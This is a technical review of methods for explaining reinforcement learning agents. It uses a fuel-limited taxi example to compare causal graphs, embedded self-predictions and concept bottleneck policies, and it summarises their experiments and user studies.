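# Limits of explaining reinforcement learning agents through domain knowledge, policy analysis or environment analysis

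## What has to be known to explain a reinforcement learning agent

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to maximize its total reward over time. Engineers have applied it to traffic control, robot motion and board games. Nobody shows the agent the right action, and in many recent systems, a neural network stores what the agent has learned across a very large number of parameters. The people who work with such an agent may have no idea why it took a particular action, even when it performs well.

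Explainable reinforcement learning tries to give reasons for an agent's actions. One motive is trust. Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, describe a navigation agent that gives its user odd directions without explaining them. The detour may just be a precaution against a traffic jam, but the user cannot tell. Another motive is control. Milani, Topin and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, point out that people who do not understand how an agent works find it hard to intervene when they need to.

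Many methods for explaining reinforcement learning agents are post-hoc, meaning they produce an explanation after training, for an agent whose designers did not plan for one. The information for the explanation may come from a person who knows the task, from the trained agent, or from the environment in which the agent learned. Which of these sources an explainer can use, and whether the explanation answers the question, depends on how these agents work.

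### A taxi that drives the wrong way

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Model Transforms* (Finkelstein, Liu and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of a taxi on a grid. The taxi can move in four directions, pick up its one passenger and drop her off. Walls block some of the moves. Every action carries a small penalty, and delivering the passenger to her destination earns a large reward. An onlooker who knows the taxi's actions and rewards expects it to head towards the passenger. When it drives to a fuel station instead, the onlooker asks why, because she does not know that the taxi needs fuel to move.

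The standard formal model of such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP, usually written $\langle S, A, P, R, \gamma \rangle$. $S$ is the set of states. For the taxi, a state consists of the taxi's location, the passenger's location and destination, and the remaining fuel. $A$ is the set of actions, which here are the four moves, picking up, dropping off and refuelling. The transition probabilities $P$ give the chance that an action taken in a given state leads to each possible next state. For example, they specify that a taxi with an empty tank stays where it is. $R$ is the reward function, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count.

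Under the Markov assumption, as Puiutta and Veith (2020) state it in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, the next state depends only on the current state and the agent's action, not on anything earlier. The state therefore has to include the taxi's fuel level, because two taxis on the same cell face different futures if one has a full tank and the other an empty one.

A policy, written $\pi$, is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. It may name a single action or give each action a probability. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is the sum of all future rewards, each shrunk by one more factor of $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The Q-value measures how good one action is by this standard:

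$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for action $a$, $r_1$ is the reward for the next action, and so on. The Q-value is the expected total discounted reward if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows its policy.

With the following invented numbers, the taxi does better to drive east first. The drop-off gives a reward of 100, every other action gives −1, $\gamma$ is 0.95, and each attempt ends after at most 60 actions. The passenger waits three cells to the west, and her destination is five cells beyond her. The fuel station is two cells to the east, and the taxi has enough fuel for two moves. If the taxi starts by driving east, it needs fifteen actions to refuel, fetch the passenger and deliver her, for a discounted total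 of about 38.5. If it starts by driving west, it runs out of fuel before it reaches either the passenger or the station and receives −1 for each of its 60 actions, for a discounted total of about −19.1.

Without the fuel limit, and with everything else unchanged, driving west leads to a delivery in ten actions and is worth about 55.6. A first step east wastes two actions and lowers the value to about 48.3, so west is better. The onlooker has therefore reasoned correctly about a task without a fuel limit, but the taxi has one, and its policy is right for that task. Finkelstein and colleagues call the policy she expects the anticipated policy. It only has to give the actions she expects in some set of states, here those of the first few moves.

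How the agent came by its Q-values matters for anyone who wants to explain it. A model-based agent learns a model of how the environment responds and uses it to work out what to do. A model-free agent learns to act without one. Q-learning, a well-known model-free method, keeps an estimate of each Q-value and corrects it after every action. Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the rule as

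$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\right)$$

where $r$ is the reward just received, $s'$ the state just reached and $\alpha$ the learning rate, which sets the size of the correction. Suppose the taxi tries driving west on a low tank. In earlier attempts it got stuck further along that road, and the estimates for those states have already sunk. The term $\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ is therefore low, and the update drags down the estimate for driving west as well. After enough attempts the taxi heads for the station whenever it should.

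During this process, the agent never stores a statement such as "a taxi without fuel cannot move". Someone explaining a model-based agent can at least search its learned transition probabilities for the fuel rule. A model-free agent behaves correctly, but the rule has left only traces in its Q-values or, if a neural network has replaced the table of values, in the network's parameters.

### Three places to look for an answer

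Domain knowledge is the features, predicates, concepts, or causal graph (a diagram of what influences what) that a person supplies about a task for use in explanations. Someone who runs a taxi company could name "fuel left" and "distance to the passenger" as features and draw a graph in which fuel makes driving possible and driving makes delivery possible. An explainer can then answer that the taxi went to the station because its tank was nearly empty and it could not deliver passengers without fuel. This answer is easy to read because a person chose its vocabulary, but it depends on that person having thought of fuel. An onlooker could not have drawn the graph herself, and if its author had forgotten fuel, the explainer would have had to attribute the detour to another feature.

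Policy analysis starts from the trained policy's outputs, internals or recorded behaviour. An explainer can change only the fuel reading in a street scene and see whether the taxi turns round. A saliency map, which shows the parts of the input that most affect the policy's output, might highlight the fuel gauge. A small decision tree that imitates the policy might contain the line "if fuel is below three, head for the station". These methods give evidence about the agent itself, and they show that the fuel reading changes its action. The policy does not contain the reason why fuel should matter, and readers who know about cars supply it without noticing. If the fuel level were an unlabelled number in the input, they would learn only that the fourth number matters.

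The reason the taxi drives east is in its environment. Environment analysis explains behavior using elements of the MDP, such as the reward function or the transition function, and the explanation depends largely on which element the explainer picks. The taxi's transition function includes the fact that moves fail when the tank is empty, but its reward function does not include fuel. An explainer who looked only at rewards would conclude that the taxi drives east to earn the fare at the end, which the onlooker already knew. Finkelstein and colleagues propose changing the environment instead. They would remove the fuel requirement and train the taxi again. If it then headed for the passenger, they would offer the fuel requirement as the explanation.

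An explanation also depends on what the observer believes about the task, which none of these sources provide because neither the policy nor the MDP contains it. The same detour would need a different explanation if the observer knew about the fuel limit but had not noticed a wall. Finkelstein and colleagues account for this by making the policy the observer anticipates a separate input.

### Where the three groups come from

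The division into domain knowledge, policy analysis and environment analysis comes from the opening pages of the same paper, where Finkelstein and colleagues use it to motivate their own method. They discuss the alternatives in only a few sentences. They write that domain knowledge may not always be available, and that methods that look at the environment usually study one chosen element, such as the reward function, without using the rest of the formal model. They state no objection to policy analysis, saying only that it involves processing the policy after training, for instance by reasoning about the structure of the neural network. Elsewhere in the paper, they describe their own method as a post-processing approach too.

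The experiments also do not test the claim that the other approaches fall short. The claim may be right, but the paper assumes it. The experiments covered 12 environments and compared three versions of the method's search procedure on computing time and on how closely the agent's behaviour in the altered environment matched the anticipated policy. They did not include saliency maps, imitating trees or causal graphs. A planning program generated the anticipated policies, and the paper suggests involving human users in later work.

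The omission is common. Of the 238 papers in his survey that deal directly with explainable reinforcement learning, Saulières counts 55 that compare their explanations with those of another method from the field. So there is little direct evidence on which kind of explanation works better, and most of what follows about the limits of each kind is based on tests of single methods or inferred from their inputs.

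Researchers have also sorted these methods in several other ways. Puiutta and Veith adopted a scheme from explainable machine learning that separates methods by whether the agent is understandable by construction (intrinsic) or explained afterwards (post-hoc), and by whether the explanation covers the agent's whole behaviour (global) or one decision (local). *TREX* (2026) still describes this scheme as commonly used. Critics find it too general because it leaves out rewards, policies and everything else specific to reinforcement learning.

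Milani and colleagues sorted a sample of 49 papers by the part of the agent that each explains. Feature importance explanations identify what in the current state led to an action. Learning process and MDP explanations identify the past experiences or components of the environment that led to the present behaviour, and policy-level explanations describe behaviour over the long run. Qing and colleagues objected that these categories overlap. A policy written as a readable program, for example, explains both single actions and long-term goals. They proposed four categories instead: agent model, reward, state and task. In *Explainability in reinforcement learning* (2022), Krajna, Brcic and colleagues begin their classification with the number of time steps that affect a decision. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) uses five groups.

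Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers for a survey published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2026, and found no consensus on any of these schemes. He adds another, which classifies methods by what they explain (a policy, a sequence of events or a single action) and how they explain it. He places Finkelstein and colleagues' method among the policy explanations, under MDPs that people can read.

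The three sources also overlap. A technique that Zhengxian Lin, Kim-Ho Lam and Alan Fern published in 2021 draws on all of them. A person designs features, such as the estimated distance to the goal, and the agent computes its Q-values from predictions about those features. For the taxi, an explanation could set a fuller tank against a longer route to the passenger. The features are domain knowledge, and the predictions concern what the environment will do next. The explanation is also an analysis of the policy, because the agent acts on these Q-values. Finkelstein and colleagues mention the technique as an example of studying one element of the model. Milani and colleagues put it under learning process and MDP, with other methods that model the domain. In Saulières's scheme, it explains single actions by their expected outcomes.

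The three groups overlap, and a method that belongs to two of them needs the inputs of both. The grouping is still useful for judging whether an explanation is possible at all, because that depends first on the inputs it needs, and the groups are sorted by those inputs. Other schemes sort explanations mostly by when they appear, what they are about or what form they take.

### Unavailable, unfaithful, uninformative

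A method cannot explain an agent if the input it needs does not exist or nobody can access it. Reward decomposition, for example, splits the reward into named parts and learns a separate Q-value for each. Milani and colleagues note that the designer has to make this split before training. If a taxi agent has already trained on a single undivided reward, the method cannot explain it unless someone trains it again. Puiutta and Veith nevertheless list reward decomposition among the post-hoc methods, a label that would lead readers to expect it to work on an agent that has already been trained.

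An unfaithful explanation misdescribes what drives the agent. Some systems learn from examples of people putting actions into words, and then generate similar sentences for an agent's behaviour. Milani and colleagues warn that such rationalizations can be plausible but invalid, and may increase people's trust without justifying it. Suppose the taxi always began with a low tank in training. It could have learned to visit the station at the start of every trip, whatever the gauge showed. A sentence generator trained on human drivers' words would still produce "I was low on fuel", and the onlooker would believe it until she saw the taxi make the same detour with a full tank.

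An explanation can also be true of the agent but uninformative, because it leaves the question unanswered. The statement "Driving east has a Q-value of 38.5 and driving west has one of −19.1" is correct, and for a Q-learning agent it gives the immediate cause of the choice, but it doesn't explain why east should be worth more.

Whether an explanation is informative depends on what the listener already knows. Krajna and colleagues give the example of a man who has lung problems and lives near a waste incinerator. Someone who knows where he lives needs to be told that burning waste releases particles that carry carcinogens deep into the lungs, while someone who knows the dangers of incinerators needs to be told that he lives next to one. The same applies to the taxi's detour. An onlooker who has never heard of the fuel limit needs to know the rule, a mechanic who knows the rule needs the gauge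 reading, and neither would learn anything from the other's explanation.

This makes uninformative explanations hard to detect by testing the agent. An engineer can check a claim about the fuel gauge by changing the reading and watching the taxi, but only the people who asked for an explanation can show whether it helped them. Researchers have seldom studied these people. Milani and colleagues found user studies in 12 of the 49 papers they surveyed, and Saulières found them in 55 of 238. Milani and colleagues add that some of those studies give an incomplete picture, because researchers need to find out whether an explanation is useful and accurately describes the agent, as well as whether people believe it is useful.

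## Explanations from hand-made features and causal graphs

Two methods use a person's knowledge of a task to explain an agent. For an action influence model, the person draws a graph of causes and effects, and the agent trains as usual. For embedded self-predictions, the person chooses features before training, and the agent has to base its decisions on forecasts of those features.

### Reading answers off a causal graph

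Some cognitive scientists hold that people explain events through causes and effects, and through what would have happened if something had been different. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2020) uses this idea to explain model-free agents. Its method starts from a structural causal model, which is a set of variables and equations. Each variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables, except for exogenous variables, whose values come from outside the model.

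An action influence model adds the agent's actions to a causal model. It is a pair $(\mathcal{S}_a, \mathcal{F})$. The signature $\mathcal{S}_a = (\mathcal{U}, \mathcal{V}, \mathcal{R}, \mathcal{A})$ lists the exogenous variables, the endogenous variables, the values each variable can take, and the actions. $\mathcal{F}$ contains an equation $F_{X.A}$ for every variable $X$ and every action $A$ that influences it. In the graph, each arrow runs from a cause to an effect and is labeled with an action. Variables with no outgoing arrows represent rewards.

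The main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build bases and armies. The agent can build a supply depot, build barracks, train marines or attack. Its model has nine state variables. The number of units it owns, $A_n$, depends on its supply depots $S$ and barracks $B$, but only when it trains marines (action $A_m$). The equation for this is $F_{A_n.A_m}(S,B)$.

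A person draws the arrows in the causal graph, and a program learns only how strong each influence is. While the agent trains, the program stores the state, action, reward and next state at each step, and fits the graph's equations to these records by regression. A record in which the agent builds a depot updates only the equations for that action.

To answer a "why" question, the program follows the arrows from the action to the rewards. Listing every variable along the way could overwhelm readers when the graph is large, so the answer includes only the variable the action changes first, the variables just before the rewards, and the rewards themselves. Madumal and colleagues kept the end of the chain because psychologists had found that people treat the goal as the most important part of explaining an action.

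A "why not" answer compares two causal chains. Suppose a viewer asks why the agent built a supply depot instead of barracks when it had one depot, two barracks and 22 units. The program uses the equations to simulate the conditions under which barracks would have been the better choice, and gets the same state but with three depots. It then builds its answer from this difference and the agent's goal. The printed answer is that building a depot is more desirable in order to have more depots, because the goal is to destroy more enemy units and buildings. It leaves out the number three, so the viewer doesn't learn when to expect barracks.

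For the taxi, the shortened chain can drop the very thing the onlooker needs. Suppose the person who draws the graph treats the whole detour as one action, "drive to station". The variables that follow from it are

$$\text{at station} \xrightarrow{\text{refuel}} \text{fuel} \xrightarrow{\text{drive}} \text{at passenger} \xrightarrow{\text{pick up}} \text{aboard} \xrightarrow{\text{drop off}} \text{delivered}$$

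The full chain answers her question because it includes fuel. The shortened answer omits fuel and keeps "at station", "aboard" and "delivered", so she learns that the taxi goes to the station to carry and deliver its passenger. If the graph had treated the trip and the refuelling as a single action, fuel would have come first and stayed in the answer. Madumal and colleagues assumed that the program has no information about the listener's beliefs, and noted that such information could help determine which intermediate variables to keep.

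### What 120 viewers learned

Madumal and colleagues tested the answers on 120 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk and divided into four groups of 30. The first group only watched video of the agent playing. The second also received explanations from an older method, which states that an action is likely to increase a certain variable. The third received the causal answers, and the fourth received a more detailed version whose graph included low-level actions.

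Each participant watched five 15-second clips, asked as many "why" and "why not" questions as they liked (if their group received explanations), and rated the explanations. They then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct prediction earned two points, "I don't know" earned one and a wrong prediction none.

The causal group averaged 10.90 out of 16 points, the detailed causal group 10.20, the older method's group 8.97 and the video-only group 8.53. Someone who answered "I don't know" every time would have scored 8. The causal group's lead was statistically significant over both the older method's group (p = 0.034) and the video-only group (p = 0.006), but the detailed causal group's lead over those two groups was not. With no credit for "I don't know", the causal group averaged about 68% correct and the video-only group about 53%.

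The causal group also rated its explanations higher than the older method's group did, by 1.0 point for sufficient detail, 0.9 for completeness and 0.7 for satisfaction on five-point scales. Ratings for understanding did not differ significantly, even though the causal group made better predictions.

None of the four trust ratings (confident, predictable, reliable and safe) differed significantly between the groups. But the paper's abstract lists trust among the measures on which causal explanations did better, and a later survey, *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2023), repeats the claim in what appears to be a description of this study. The null result doesn't necessarily count against the explanations, because understanding a mediocre player better gives people no reason to trust it more, and Madumal and colleagues suggest that their agent may not be a trustworthy player.

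### A good idea or the agent's reason

The answers helped viewers make better predictions, but they could still misdescribe how the agent decides, because the structural equations describe what actions do to the environment. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a follow-up by Madumal's group, acknowledges that the equations show why an action would be a good idea, which may differ from why the agent chose it. For example, a taxi agent that visits the station regardless of its fuel level would get the same fuel explanation as one that uses its fuel level to decide.

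The group had also used the equations to predict the agent's next action. For each equation, the program computed how much the action would change the variable, and it predicted the action with the largest change. The group reasoned that an agent close to the best policy will do whatever has the most effect. This rule is crude because a move east and a move west each shift the taxi by one cell, so even perfect equations for driving would not show which move to expect.

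In the follow-up, the group instead trained a small decision tree to imitate the agent. The tree had no more leaves than the agent had actions. The table shows the percentage of actions that each method predicted correctly. For the equations, it shows the result from the best of three types of regression.

| Task | Structural equations | Imitating tree |
|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole | 86.0 | 96.8 |
| Mountain Car | 69.7 | 88.7 |
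| Taxi | 74.2 | 82.4 |
| Lunar Lander | 72.1 | 72.8 |
| Bipedal Walker | 56.9 | 68.0 |
| StarCraft II | 94.7 | 97.4 |

A low score for the equations may come from the prediction rule or from the equations. Bipedal Walker has continuous actions, which Madumal and colleagues say their model cannot handle accurately. Poor equations also make the "why not" answers worse, because the program uses them to simulate the comparison case. In the StarCraft II example, an error could make the answer say five depots instead of three, and the viewer would have no way to notice.

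The follow-up also changed what the answers contain. The group had 30 people write 240 explanations of StarCraft II agents, and these explanations often mentioned a later action that the current one makes possible, such as training soldiers once barracks are built. Psychologists call this an opportunity chain, in which A enables B and B causes C. A distal explanation includes the later action, the relevant variables from the imitating tree and the goal from the causal graph. A recurrent neural network (a network for sequences) predicts the later action from the agent's recent states and actions. For the taxi, a distal explanation could be that it drives to the station to enable refuelling, because the goal is to deliver the passenger, which is close to what the onlooker wants to know.

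Ninety people then tested the explanations in three scenarios built with StarCraft II. Distal explanations led to better predictions than video alone in all three. They clearly beat the plain causal answers only in a collaborative scenario, where participants had to choose the action that would best help the agent. In that scenario, 81% chose correctly with distal explanations, compared with 50% with causal answers.

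The same study found weaker support for the original method than the first study had. In the adversarial scenario, participants were right 53% of the time with causal answers and 38% with video alone, but this difference was significant on only one of the two statistical tests used. The differences in the rescue scenario (71% against 62%) and the collaborative scenario (50% against 46%) were not significant on either test.

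### Decisions built from forecasts

An explanation can give the agent's own reason if the agent has to use the quantities in the explanation to decide. *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions* (Lin, Lam and Fern, 2020) first described embedded self-predictions, which work this way.

A designer writes a list of features $F = \langle f_1, \dots, f_n \rangle$, each of which is a number that a program can compute from the state and the action, such as energy used or change in altitude. For every action, the agent learns to forecast the discounted future total of each feature:

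$$Q_F^{\pi}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, F_0 + \gamma F_1 + \gamma^2 F_2 + \dots \;\middle|\; \text{start in } s,\ \text{take } a,\ \text{then follow } \pi \,\right]$$

This is the definition of the Q-value with features in place of rewards. A second network, the combining function $\hat{C}$, turns the forecasts into an estimated Q-value, and the agent takes the action with the highest one:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) = \hat{C}\big(\hat{Q}_F(s,a)\big)$$

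The forecasts describe what will happen under the agent's policy, and the policy depends on the forecasts, so training has to adjust both at once. The agent updates the combining function with an ordinary Q-learning target, and the forecasts with a target made of the current features plus the discounted forecast for the next state. Lin and colleagues proved that a version using tables instead of networks converges to the best policy if the features are expressive enough to represent its value, but they have no such proof for neural networks. Expressive features also do not guarantee an explanation. A single feature equal to the reward would meet the condition, but its forecast would just be the Q-value.

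To explain why the agent prefers action $a$ to action $b$, the program takes the difference between their forecasts, $\Delta_F = \hat{Q}_F(s,a) - \hat{Q}_F(s,b)$, and gives each feature a weight. Lin and colleagues call the explanation sound if the weighted differences add up to the whole preference:

$$\hat{Q}(s,a) - \hat{Q}(s,b) = \sum_i \theta_i \, \Delta_{F,i}$$

If $\hat{C}$ is linear, its own coefficients serve as the weights. If not, the program uses integrated gradients, a technique that averages the slope of a function along the straight line between two inputs. With $X_a$ and $X_b$ as the forecasts for the two actions,

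$$\theta_i = \int_0^1 \frac{\partial \hat{C}\big(X_b + \alpha (X_a - X_b)\big)}{\partial X_i} \, d\alpha$$

When there are many features, the program shows a minimal sufficient explanation, which is the smallest set of contributions in favour of $a$ that together outweigh all the contributions against it.

In the earlier taxi example, suppose the features count deliveries, other actions and failed moves. The discounted forecast is 0.488 deliveries and 10.2 other actions if the taxi first drives east, and no deliveries and 19.1 other actions if it first drives west. A combining function that multiplies deliveries by 100 and other actions by −1 reproduces the Q-values exactly. East is better by 57.6 points, of which 48.8 come from deliveries and 8.8 from the smaller number of other actions. The minimal sufficient explanation is "deliveries" alone.

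This answer is sound, but the onlooker still doesn't know why driving west leads to no delivery. The forecast of failed moves (17.1 for west and 0 for east) would point her towards the reason, but it contributes nothing to the preference. A failed move carries the same penalty as a successful one, so the forecast needs no weight in the combining function.

An example from the paper shows how the method can help find faults in an agent. In Cart Pole, the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright without running off the track. When the cart was close to the right edge and moving right, the agent preferred to push left, and the explanation gave the cart's position as the main reason, as one would hope. Lin and colleagues then reversed the sign of every value in the state, which put the cart near the left edge and moving left. The agent still preferred to push left, which would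 take it off the track, and the explanation now gave the pole's angle as the main reason. They concluded that the agent had not learned how dangerous the left edge was, presumably because it had rarely encountered such states in training.

Lin and colleagues compared their agents with standard deep Q-learning agents over ten training runs each. In Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, their agents learned about as fast as the standard agents and reached about the same performance. In Tug of War, a two-player strategy game that the researchers built on StarCraft II, an agent with 17 features won nearly every game and learned more steadily than the standard agents. An agent with the same network layout but no features to forecast failed to learn when it had to pass everything through 17 numbers.

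Soundness guarantees only that the contributions add up to the agent's preference, so the forecasts can still be wrong. Average errors were small by the end of training, but in Tug of War some forecasts of the number of surviving units were negative. The paper also has no user study, so its evidence that the explanations are useful comes from examples that the researchers interpreted themselves.

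### When the person's part is missing or wrong

Suppose someone draws a causal graph for the taxi that includes its location, whether the passenger is aboard and whether she has been delivered, but forgets fuel. Early in training, the taxi often runs out of fuel, so the records contain both successful and failed moves from the same cell. Without the fuel level, the regression can only average them. If one in ten recorded moves west failed, the equation predicts that a move west covers 0.9 of a cell.

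The program can still answer that the taxi drives east to change its location, because the goal is to deliver the passenger. The onlooker has reason to doubt this, since she can see the taxi driving away from her. A graph that included traffic could mislead her more seriously. If the taxi was often low on fuel when traffic was heavy, the regression would attribute the failed moves to traffic. The program could then explain the detour as a way round a jam, and she would have no reason to doubt it.

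Distal explanations also leave out variables missing from the causal graph, even though they draw on evidence that could reveal the omission. If the graph's author forgot fuel, the tree that imitates the agent may still test the fuel level, and the sequence network may still predict that the taxi will refuel. The method discards both pieces of evidence because it keeps only the variables and later actions that also appear in the causal chain.

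Missing features do less harm to embedded self-predictions. Even if the designer leaves out every feature related to fuel, the forecasting network still receives the full state, including the fuel gauge, so it can correctly forecast that driving west will not lead to a delivery. The explanation is still true of the agent, but it cannot include the fuel limit.

Madumal's group did not test what happens when a graph is wrong, but researchers in neighbouring fields have studied similar errors. *Beyond Conditional Independence* (2026), on finding the root causes of system faults, proves that a graph with too few links can rule out the true cause. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (2023) gives an example with face images in which a wrong graph led to a very different account of what would have changed. Some later methods learn the graph from data, but this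 would not add a variable that nobody supplied. One of them, *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026), still assumes that the set of variables includes every relevant one.

For some tasks, nobody can draw the causal graph. Saulières identifies the hand-made causal model as the shortcoming of distal explanations, and Madumal's group concedes that drawing one may be infeasible in larger domains. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (2023) counts one equation for each pair of an action and a variable in a full action influence model. With four actions and nine variables, a person would have to decide which causes belong in each of 36 equations, though many could be trivial.

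Experts may also disagree with each other. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd*, gave 20 people written descriptions of eight variables in a simplified model of lung disease and asked which ones cause which. Their answers varied widely in strength and confidence, and they agreed broadly on some pairs but much less on others. A real task may have no reference graph to settle such disagreements, so two careful people could explain the same agent differently.

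A correct graph can also be too obvious to help. Zhang and colleagues point out that in a strategy game with many units, each type of unit can do only certain things. The link from attacking units to damage on the enemy's base is therefore always present, and a viewer learns little from it beyond what the screen already shows.

Engineers cannot add embedded self-predictions to a trained agent, because the method defines how the agent computes its Q-values. They could train new networks to forecast features for an existing policy, but Lin and colleagues warn that differences between such forecasts may not explain the agent's preference, since the agent may never have used them. An action influence model is easier to add later, because it only needs records of play. But these records may be unbalanced. A well-trained taxi agent almost never runs out of fuel, so its recent trips contain little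 evidence of what happens when it does.

### Whose categories the explanation uses

Lin and colleagues expected objections to hand-made features, but argue that for many applications the features are worth the effort of obtaining them. Without meaningful features, an explanation has to be a picture laid over raw input, such as a saliency map, which each viewer has to interpret. They add that many tasks already have suitable features, or that experts and engineers can supply them with reasonable effort. In their own experiments, they took most of the features from the variables that define the state and the reward.

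Later work gives this argument some support. Zhang and colleagues considered methods that discover concepts automatically, and found that people still have to do much of the grouping, pruning and aligning of the results. They instead used features that experts had suggested, such as the number of units of each type.

A separate objection is that a person's categories may misrepresent the agent. This objection is strong for action influence models, because the graph comes from the explainer and the agent may have learned to act on something quite different. It is weaker for embedded self-predictions, because the agent compares actions using the forecasts. A person imposes the categories there too, but they shape the agent during training and did not make it perform worse in the three tasks. The explanation still does not show how the agent's neural network arrives at a forecast.

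The choice of vocabulary also limits what people can learn. Krajna and colleagues list discovery among the purposes of explanation. For example, a program that plays chess better than any person might teach people something new. An explanation built from existing human concepts can combine them in unfamiliar ways but cannot introduce a concept that nobody has named. This matters less for finding faults, since "pole angle" and "cart position" were enough to expose the Cart Pole agent's mistake.

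Different audiences may also need different vocabularies. Krajna and colleagues expect doctors to prefer medical concepts and patients to prefer everyday ones. An action influence model needs a new graph for each additional audience. Embedded self-predictions may require training another agent on different features, and that agent could make different decisions from the first.

Lin and colleagues make a good case that the effort of designing features is reasonable for tasks like their own, where the state variables already have names. They do not report how long the design took, so their claim is hard to extend to other tasks. An agent that receives only camera images has no such list of variables, so someone has to create one, for instance by labelling examples or asking a language model.

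## Replacing the expert with labelled examples or a language model

An agent that sees its task through a camera receives thousands of pixel values, none of which represents the fuel level on its own. Writing a formula to compute the fuel level from pixels would be very hard, but almost anyone can read the gauge in a picture of a dashboard. People can therefore supply domain knowledge by labelling examples, from which a network learns the concepts. They can also ask a language model, which has learned a good deal about taxis and fuel from its training text, to explain the agent's recorded behaviour.

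### Policies that act only on named concepts

A concept bottleneck policy is a neural network in two parts. The first part, $g$, predicts a value for each named concept from the state. The second part, $f$, chooses an action from those values alone:

$$\pi(s) = f(g(s))$$

For the taxi, $g$ might turn a camera image into "fuel for two moves, passenger three cells west, station two cells east", and $f$ might turn that into "drive east". Since $f$ never receives the image, the image can affect the action only through the concept values. A hand-drawn causal graph doesn't guarantee this. Embedded self-predictions do, but they forecast an action's results. The concepts here describe the present state, so an explanation built on them can mention the low fuel but not the failed delivery.

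People can also change a concept value and see what the agent would do. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) shows this in DoorKey, a grid task in which the agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Correcting just one concept, whether the door was open, corrected the agent's action.

An earlier way of training such a policy adds the concept errors to the usual reinforcement learning loss, with a weight $\lambda_C$:

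$$L(\theta) = L^{\text{RL}}(\theta) + \lambda_C L^{C}(\theta)$$

This requires the true concept values for every state the agent meets in training. People can label a fixed set of images once for image classification, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its own data, which change as it improves. An untrained taxi agent gets stuck near its starting point, so its first thousand images may never show a passenger on board. When Ye and colleagues ran the earlier method on five tasks, it used between 1 million and 15 million labels per task.

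### How LICORICE spends its labels

LICORICE works with a fixed budget of labels, which it divides equally over several rounds (from two to five in the main experiments). Each round has five steps:

1. The program runs the current policy and keeps each visited state with a small probability, until it has four to ten times as many candidates as it can afford to label.
2. It trains five separate concept predictors on the labels collected so far and measures how much they disagree about each candidate.
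3. It asks the annotator to label the states with the most disagreement, and returns to step 2 until it has spent the round's budget.
4. It trains the policy's own concept predictor $g$ on all the labels.
5. It freezes $g$ and trains $f$ by ordinary reinforcement learning. The improved policy collects the states for the next round.

For concepts with separate categories, the disagreement about a state is the share of the $N$ predictors that do not give the most common answer:

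$$\alpha(s) = 1 - \max_{c} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\tilde g_i(s) = c\big]$$

If three of the five predictors classify the taxi's tank as low and two as half full, the disagreement is 0.4. If all five agree, it is zero, and a label would probably improve them little. For continuous concepts, the program uses the variance of the predictions instead.

Consecutive states are nearly identical, so the random selection in step 1 keeps only 2% or 10% of them to spread the labels over more varied situations. Ye and colleagues removed the components one at a time and found that different tasks depended on different ones. With a single round, the score in an image-based version of Cart Pole fell from 100% to 53% of the maximum. Without the random selection, the score in DoorKey fell from 99% to 78%. Without the choice by disagreement, the score in DynamicObstacles, where the agent avoids moving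 balls, fell from 99% to 58%, though that figure is an average over runs that varied widely.

The table shows the main results. Scores are fractions of the reward earned by an agent trained on the true concept values. Concept error is the share of wrong predictions, except in Cart Pole, where it is the mean squared error. The last two columns show the results when GPT-4o, a vision-language model from 2024, supplied the labels.

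| Task | Labels | Score | Concept error | Score with GPT-4o | Concept error with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart Pole (images) | 500 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| DoorKey | 300 | 0.99 | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.31 |
| DynamicObstacles | 300 | 0.99 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Boxing (Atari) | 3,000 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| Pong (Atari) | 5,000 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.13 | 0.71 |

With true labels, the agents scored about as well as agents trained on millions of labels. Simpler methods given the same number of labels sometimes earned nearly as much reward. The best of them reached 99% in DynamicObstacles, 98% in Pong and 96% in Boxing, but only 89% in DoorKey and 36% in Cart Pole.

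Each label covers every concept in a state, so the budgets understate the work. DoorKey has 12 concepts, so 300 labels mean 3,600 separate answers, and Pong's 5,000 labels mean 35,000. A program supplied all these answers in place of a perfect human annotator, reading the true values from the tasks' source code or the games' memory. Real annotators would struggle with some of the concepts, such as the jerk of Pong's paddle (the rate at which its acceleration changes), which has 704 possible values.

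GPT-4o's mistakes show which concepts are hard to read from pictures. In Cart Pole, it judged the cart's position and the pole's angle well but not their speeds, which it had to infer from several frames. In DoorKey, it was wrong 38% of the time on the yes-or-no question of whether the door was open. Newer models may label better, so the low scores in the table are not necessarily the limit of the approach.

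### High scores on wrong concepts

In Pong, LICORICE agents reached 99% of the maximum score with 1,000 labels, but 65% of their concept predictions were wrong. With 5,000 labels, the score rose by one point and the concept error fell to 24%. An engineer who looked only at the score would have stopped at 1,000 labels, when most of the agent's concept predictions were still wrong.

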